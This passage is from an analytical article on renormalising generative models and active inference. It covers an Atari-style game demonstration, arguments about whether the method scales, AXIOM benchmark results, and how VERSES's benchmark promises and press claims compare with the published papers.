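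This phase ends when the agent can travel between at least 64 rewarded states in any order. The authors call the resulting network a pullback attractor, a term from dynamical systems for a set of states that a system keeps returning to. Here it means the agent can go on earning rewards indefinitely. The agent reached this point after about 170 games, when the model had more than 2,000 states. Removing dead ends left 986. The authors estimate that expert play requires about 1,000 of the 258,552 transitions the rules allow.

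In the third phase, the agent played the game itself and continued to learn. It played 50 games of 200 frames, earning the maximum of 11 rewards in each, with no losses. The model added about 50 states during the first 20 games and then stopped growing. Since the agent played perfectly from the first game, its skill came from the first two phases and from planning, and further play mainly made it more confident.

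The authors then merged states that predicted the same rewards, punishments and paddle positions. This reduced the model from 1,037 states to about 700. The agent still avoided losses, but it was uncertain more often and sometimes hit targets that earned nothing, to keep the ball in play.

These results are stronger than those for the earlier games, because the task is harder and the authors report 50 games instead of one short run. The method used about 27,000 frames of experience before the agent began to play, 10,000 in the first phase and about 17,000 in the second. The true total is higher, because the second phase left out random games without a reward, and the authors do not say how many there were. They criticise reinforcement learning for sample inefficiency, but do not test a reinforcement-learning agent on the same game.

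Performance also depends on when learning stops. When the authors ended the second phase at 32 connected rewarded states and skipped the third, the agent began missing the ball after about 200 frames. They have no rule for choosing the stopping point in advance and suggest trying different amounts of training until the agent plays well.

The agent still has to see a transition before it can use it. It cannot apply what it learns about the ball's movement in one part of the grid to another part, because the model has no concept of distance or motion. Each possible outcome of a random event also needs its own path, so a very unpredictable game would make the transition table too large. The authors also think it highly unlikely that the method could learn chess, because it looks for a loop that leads from one reward to the next, and a game of chess ends at checkmate.

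## Does it scale? The case against deep learning and the response

In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues make a general argument that RGMs can scale, which is largely independent of their demonstrations. It has four premises:

1. Systems whose parts interact sparsely are renormalisable, so a model that matches such a system must be renormalisable too.
2. The model has the same mathematical form at every level.
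3. Grouping neighbouring variables keeps every table small.
4. A few examples are enough to fix the structure.

"From pixels to planning" concludes that the right coarse-graining can remove the scaling problem. It contrasts this approach with methods that start with a large, overly flexible model and then prune it.

### Sparse coupling and a common form

The argument from sparse coupling would not favour RGMs over neural networks even if a model did have to copy the process behind its data. "From pixels to planning" supports the argument by citing a 2017 result by Lin and colleagues that a deep neural network can be more efficient than a shallow one when the data come from a certain kind of hierarchical process. It also presents deep convolutional networks as an example of the same principle. RGMs and neural networks can therefore both exploit this structure, and the argument gives no reason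 to think that tables of counts learn it better than a network's weights do.

*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) proposes building models of environments from standard components. It describes RGMs as assuming that the data have a similar structure at every scale. It says this may be a limitation, although the assumption may hold for video and audio. The assumption is less obvious for a table of hospital records, where the columns have no natural neighbours.

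The model has the same form at every level by design, so the same software can process each level, but this does not guarantee that the levels will be small. A list of every frame, for example, would suit any video but could be very long. Da Costa and colleagues point out that discrete models can approximate continuous processes by rounding them to discrete values, but "scale poorly to high-dimensional spaces". They say such models need a structure such as a hierarchy to stay manageable. An RGM has a hierarchy, so the question is whether that hierarchy keeps the number of states down.

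Rounding has another drawback, which *From pixels to planning* acknowledges. In a continuous model of an epidemic, one parameter might be the recovery rate, and a researcher could change it to simulate a treatment. A discrete model may have no single parameter with that meaning. The paper suggests learning a discrete model first and then rewriting its transitions in terms of rates, but does not demonstrate this.

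### Table size and the number of states

The one-parent rule keeps the tables between levels small only if there are few states. "From pixels to planning" responds that a table can never have more columns than there are distinct images in the training set. But this limit rises with the amount of data. A model built from 130 images needs at most 130 states for whole images, while one built from 60,000 could need 60,000. Most entries in the tables would be zero, so they could be stored compactly, but the number of states would still grow.

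Limiting the size of each group does not solve this. In the follow-up paper on learning a game from scratch, Friston and colleagues allow at most 32 variables in a group. Even if each variable had only two values, a group of 32 could form about 4.3 billion patterns, so the number of states still depends on how varied the data are.

The problem is worst when several things vary independently. Suppose a ball can be in 100 positions and a paddle in ten. The top level of an RGM describes the whole scene with one state, so it could need 1,000 states to cover every combination. A second ball would raise this to 100,000. A model with a separate variable for each object would need only 210 values, 100 for each ball and ten for the paddle. The lower levels can represent distant objects separately, but the top level has to combine them. *From pixels to planning* allows several separate variables at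 a level, but the models it demonstrates each end in a single group.

"From pixels to planning" addresses the growth in states with active learning, which lets each state represent a range of similar patterns instead of one exact pattern. The paper calls the result an "optimal lossy compression", which allowed a model built from 130 digit images to classify images it had not seen.

Active learning changes the counts but not the number of states, so a new pattern has to share an existing state even if none fits it well. This keeps the model small but loses detail, and nobody has measured how much less accurate it would make the model on more varied data. Merging states afterwards has a similar drawback, as it made the agent less certain in the follow-up game.

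In November 2025, Da Costa and colleagues wrote that the current implementation of fast structure learning is "limited in scale" because it produces a "quasi-lossless compression of the data". They list both scaling and structure learning as only partly achieved, and say the core challenge is to learn structure and parameters together at scale. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RGMs have already solved the scaling problem, but it is compatible with a weaker reading of the original claim, that a good enough coarse-graining would solve the problem if someone could find it.

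Their own proposal is to fix most of a model's structure in advance. Ten variables can form more than a trillion different networks of causes, far too many to search. Da Costa and colleagues would search over only four settings:

- the number of time steps
- the number of levels
- the number of factors that vary independently
- how much the model remembers about past motion

They would also combine discrete states, which suit plans and symbols, with continuous ones, which suit physical movement. A continuous variable can represent a ball's position without a separate state for each place it might be. But they say learning the parameters of such deep models is an unsolved problem.

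### Learning from few examples

The argument that an RGM can learn from few examples is that it starts with no states and adds them as it encounters new patterns, so it never has to learn parameters it does not need. In the follow-up paper, Friston and colleagues write that reducing a large model gives a generalist that can adapt to a particular task, while building a model from nothing gives a specialist. A specialist may well need less data because it has less to learn, but this does not show that an RGM would need less data than a neural network to learn the same wide range of tasks.

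*From pixels to planning* accepts that this efficiency makes RGMs brittle. It compares the model to someone who learns to ride a bicycle from a fixed starting position and remembers only the successful attempts. After a fall, that person has to return to the starting position before riding again. More varied training would make an RGM less brittle but would also add states, so reducing one of the two main objections, brittleness and growth in size, tends to make the other worse.

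More data would not easily fix the problem with hidden objects. The model has no variable for which object is in front, so it could handle the reverse arrangement only if its training data included it. The journal version mentions this limitation, but the preprint's introduction does not. The limitation matters for planning because an agent often has to consider arrangements it has never seen.

In the follow-up paper, Friston and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning is suboptimal because it assigns values to states of the world, when an agent should evaluate its beliefs about those states. They cite its need for large amounts of data as one symptom. Their description fits simple methods such as basic Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. But other reinforcement learning methods assign values to beliefs, so the argument does not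 apply to the whole field.

### The reason for not benchmarking

*From pixels to planning* justifies not benchmarking RGMs by saying that active inference aims to maximise model evidence, the probability of the data under the model. Yet the paper also argues that evidence and accuracy on new data are equivalent on average if the training and test data come from the same distribution. The log evidence is accuracy minus complexity, and when the parameters stay fixed during a test, the complexity term disappears, leaving only accuracy. If this is right, a test on new data measures what active inference aims to maximise.

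The equivalence is limited because "accuracy" here means the log probability of the data, while a digit benchmark counts correct labels. A model could give high probabilities to images of handwritten digits and still confuse fours with nines, which is a reason to report both measures. "From pixels to planning" could have compared RGMs with other generative models by the probability each gives to the same unseen images, but it did not. In 2026, Zaghw and colleagues still listed benchmarking as a next step.

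### VERSES's benchmark campaign

VERSES, the company that employed most of the authors, did promise benchmarks. In early 2024, VERSES published a research plan that said active inference would match or beat the best deep-learning systems with far less data. The company explained that several scientists had found mathematical arguments for active inference insufficient and had asked how complete systems performed on standard tests. It called this request fair and set three targets:

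- image classification and generation, on tests such as MNIST and CIFAR (a collection of small colour photographs), by summer 2024
- Atari 100k, in which an agent learns each of 26 Atari games from 100,000 steps of play, by the end of 2024
- Melting Pot, which tests how groups of agents interact, in 2025

It also proposed a harder version of the Atari test, Atari 10k, which allows only 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes of play.

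VERSES (2024) announced "From pixels to planning" on 30 July, and one executive called RGMs "a strong contender for replacing deep learning". The release overstated the results. Its headline claimed 99% accuracy on MNIST with 90% less data, but the model reached that accuracy only on the half of the test images with the highest ELBOs. It was trained on 10,000 images, which is 83% fewer than the standard 60,000, not 90%. VERSES also listed natural language processing among the tasks that RGMs had performed, although the paper explicitly leaves language aside. The company acknowledged that the findings needed further validation and said that papers testing RGMs on MNIST and Atari would follow.

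The later results came from different models. VERSES (2025) announced on 22 January that its agents had matched or beaten leading methods on Atari games with 90% less data, and called the results preliminary. VERSES's *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* describes the system, which divides the screen into objects and predicts that each will move in a straight line until something changes its course. It does not build the hierarchy of states that defines an RGM.

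The technical post gives quantitative results only for Pong, where it compares VERSES's agent with IRIS, a deep-learning agent that uses a transformer to predict the game. VERSES's agent played almost perfectly in some runs after 10,000 steps, but its performance varied considerably with the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). VERSES also limited the challenge to games that people can learn in 12 minutes and excluded those with very infrequent rewards.

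#### AXIOM

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, give a fuller account of an object-based system. AXIOM has four parts, each of which represents its data as a mixture of simpler components:

- The first assigns pixels to objects.
- The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- The third learns a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, which all objects share.
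- The fourth predicts which motion comes next from the object's surroundings and the agent's action.

AXIOM is connected to RGMs by the way its model grows. Heins and colleagues cite "From pixels to planning" for fast structure learning but use a different rule. AXIOM scores how well its existing components explain a new observation, and adds a new component only if the best score is below a threshold. Every 500 frames, it also tries merging components in the fourth part. Because its objects share motions, what it learns about a ball in one place can apply elsewhere, which an RGM cannot do.

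The researchers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, ten simple games they had designed themselves. They compared it with two deep-learning agents: DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game, and BBF, which learns the value of actions without a model. The table gives each agent's total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
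| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it did as well as or better than both rivals in every game. Its largest leads, in Gold and Hunt, were substantial. However, the games suit its assumptions because their objects are single-coloured, move smoothly and interact only occasionally. The researchers acknowledge that they built these assumptions in by hand, and they leave Atari and Minecraft to future work. VERSES nevertheless called Gameworld 10k "an advanced successor to the Atari 100K Challenge".

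AXIOM is also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Learning and planning together took 270 to 552 milliseconds per step, at most about half of DreamerV3's time but at least twice BBF's. BBF dates from 2023, so these results do not show how AXIOM would compare with the best agents of 2026.

One result is awkward for active inference. When Heins and colleagues removed the term that rewards the agent for seeking information, AXIOM's average score rose in eight of the ten games. Many differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive were large. The researchers explain that the term can lead the agent towards situations that are informative but lower its score.

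These results may support object-based active inference, but they are not evidence that RGMs scale. Da Costa and colleagues describe RGMs and AXIOM as separate models, and their evidence that such methods can compete with neural networks comes from AXIOM. Da Costa did not co-write the AXIOM paper, which thanks him for discussions.

In June 2025, VERSES added a list of results to its research plan and said it had delivered what it promised. CIFAR and Melting Pot do not appear in any of the listed titles, and the Atari entries are for the company's own 10,000-step version. VERSES also listed tests on the code-breaking game Mastermind and on energy use in buildings, but did not identify the models used there. The only entry clearly about RGMs is the announcement of the original paper.

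VERSES had also said developers would be able to create RGM agents in Genius, its commercial software. The January 2025 announcement about Genius does not mention RGMs and describes turning the Atari research into a product as unfinished work. There seems to be no published benchmark comparing RGMs with other methods, and no product publicly documented as using them.

### Critical reception

Researchers outside the group have published little criticism of *From pixels to planning*. The journal's page lists ten citations, though this count may omit some citations of the preprint. The AXIOM paper, the follow-up on learning games, the 2025 proposal by Da Costa and colleagues and the 2026 reconstruction all cite the work, and each shares at least one author with it.

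The demand for benchmarks that VERSES described in early 2024, before the RGM paper, concerned active inference in general. It applies equally to RGMs but does not criticise how they work. The most specific published criticisms come from the original authors, especially Da Costa in his 2025 assessment of fast structure learning. No independent group appears to have published a test of the method.
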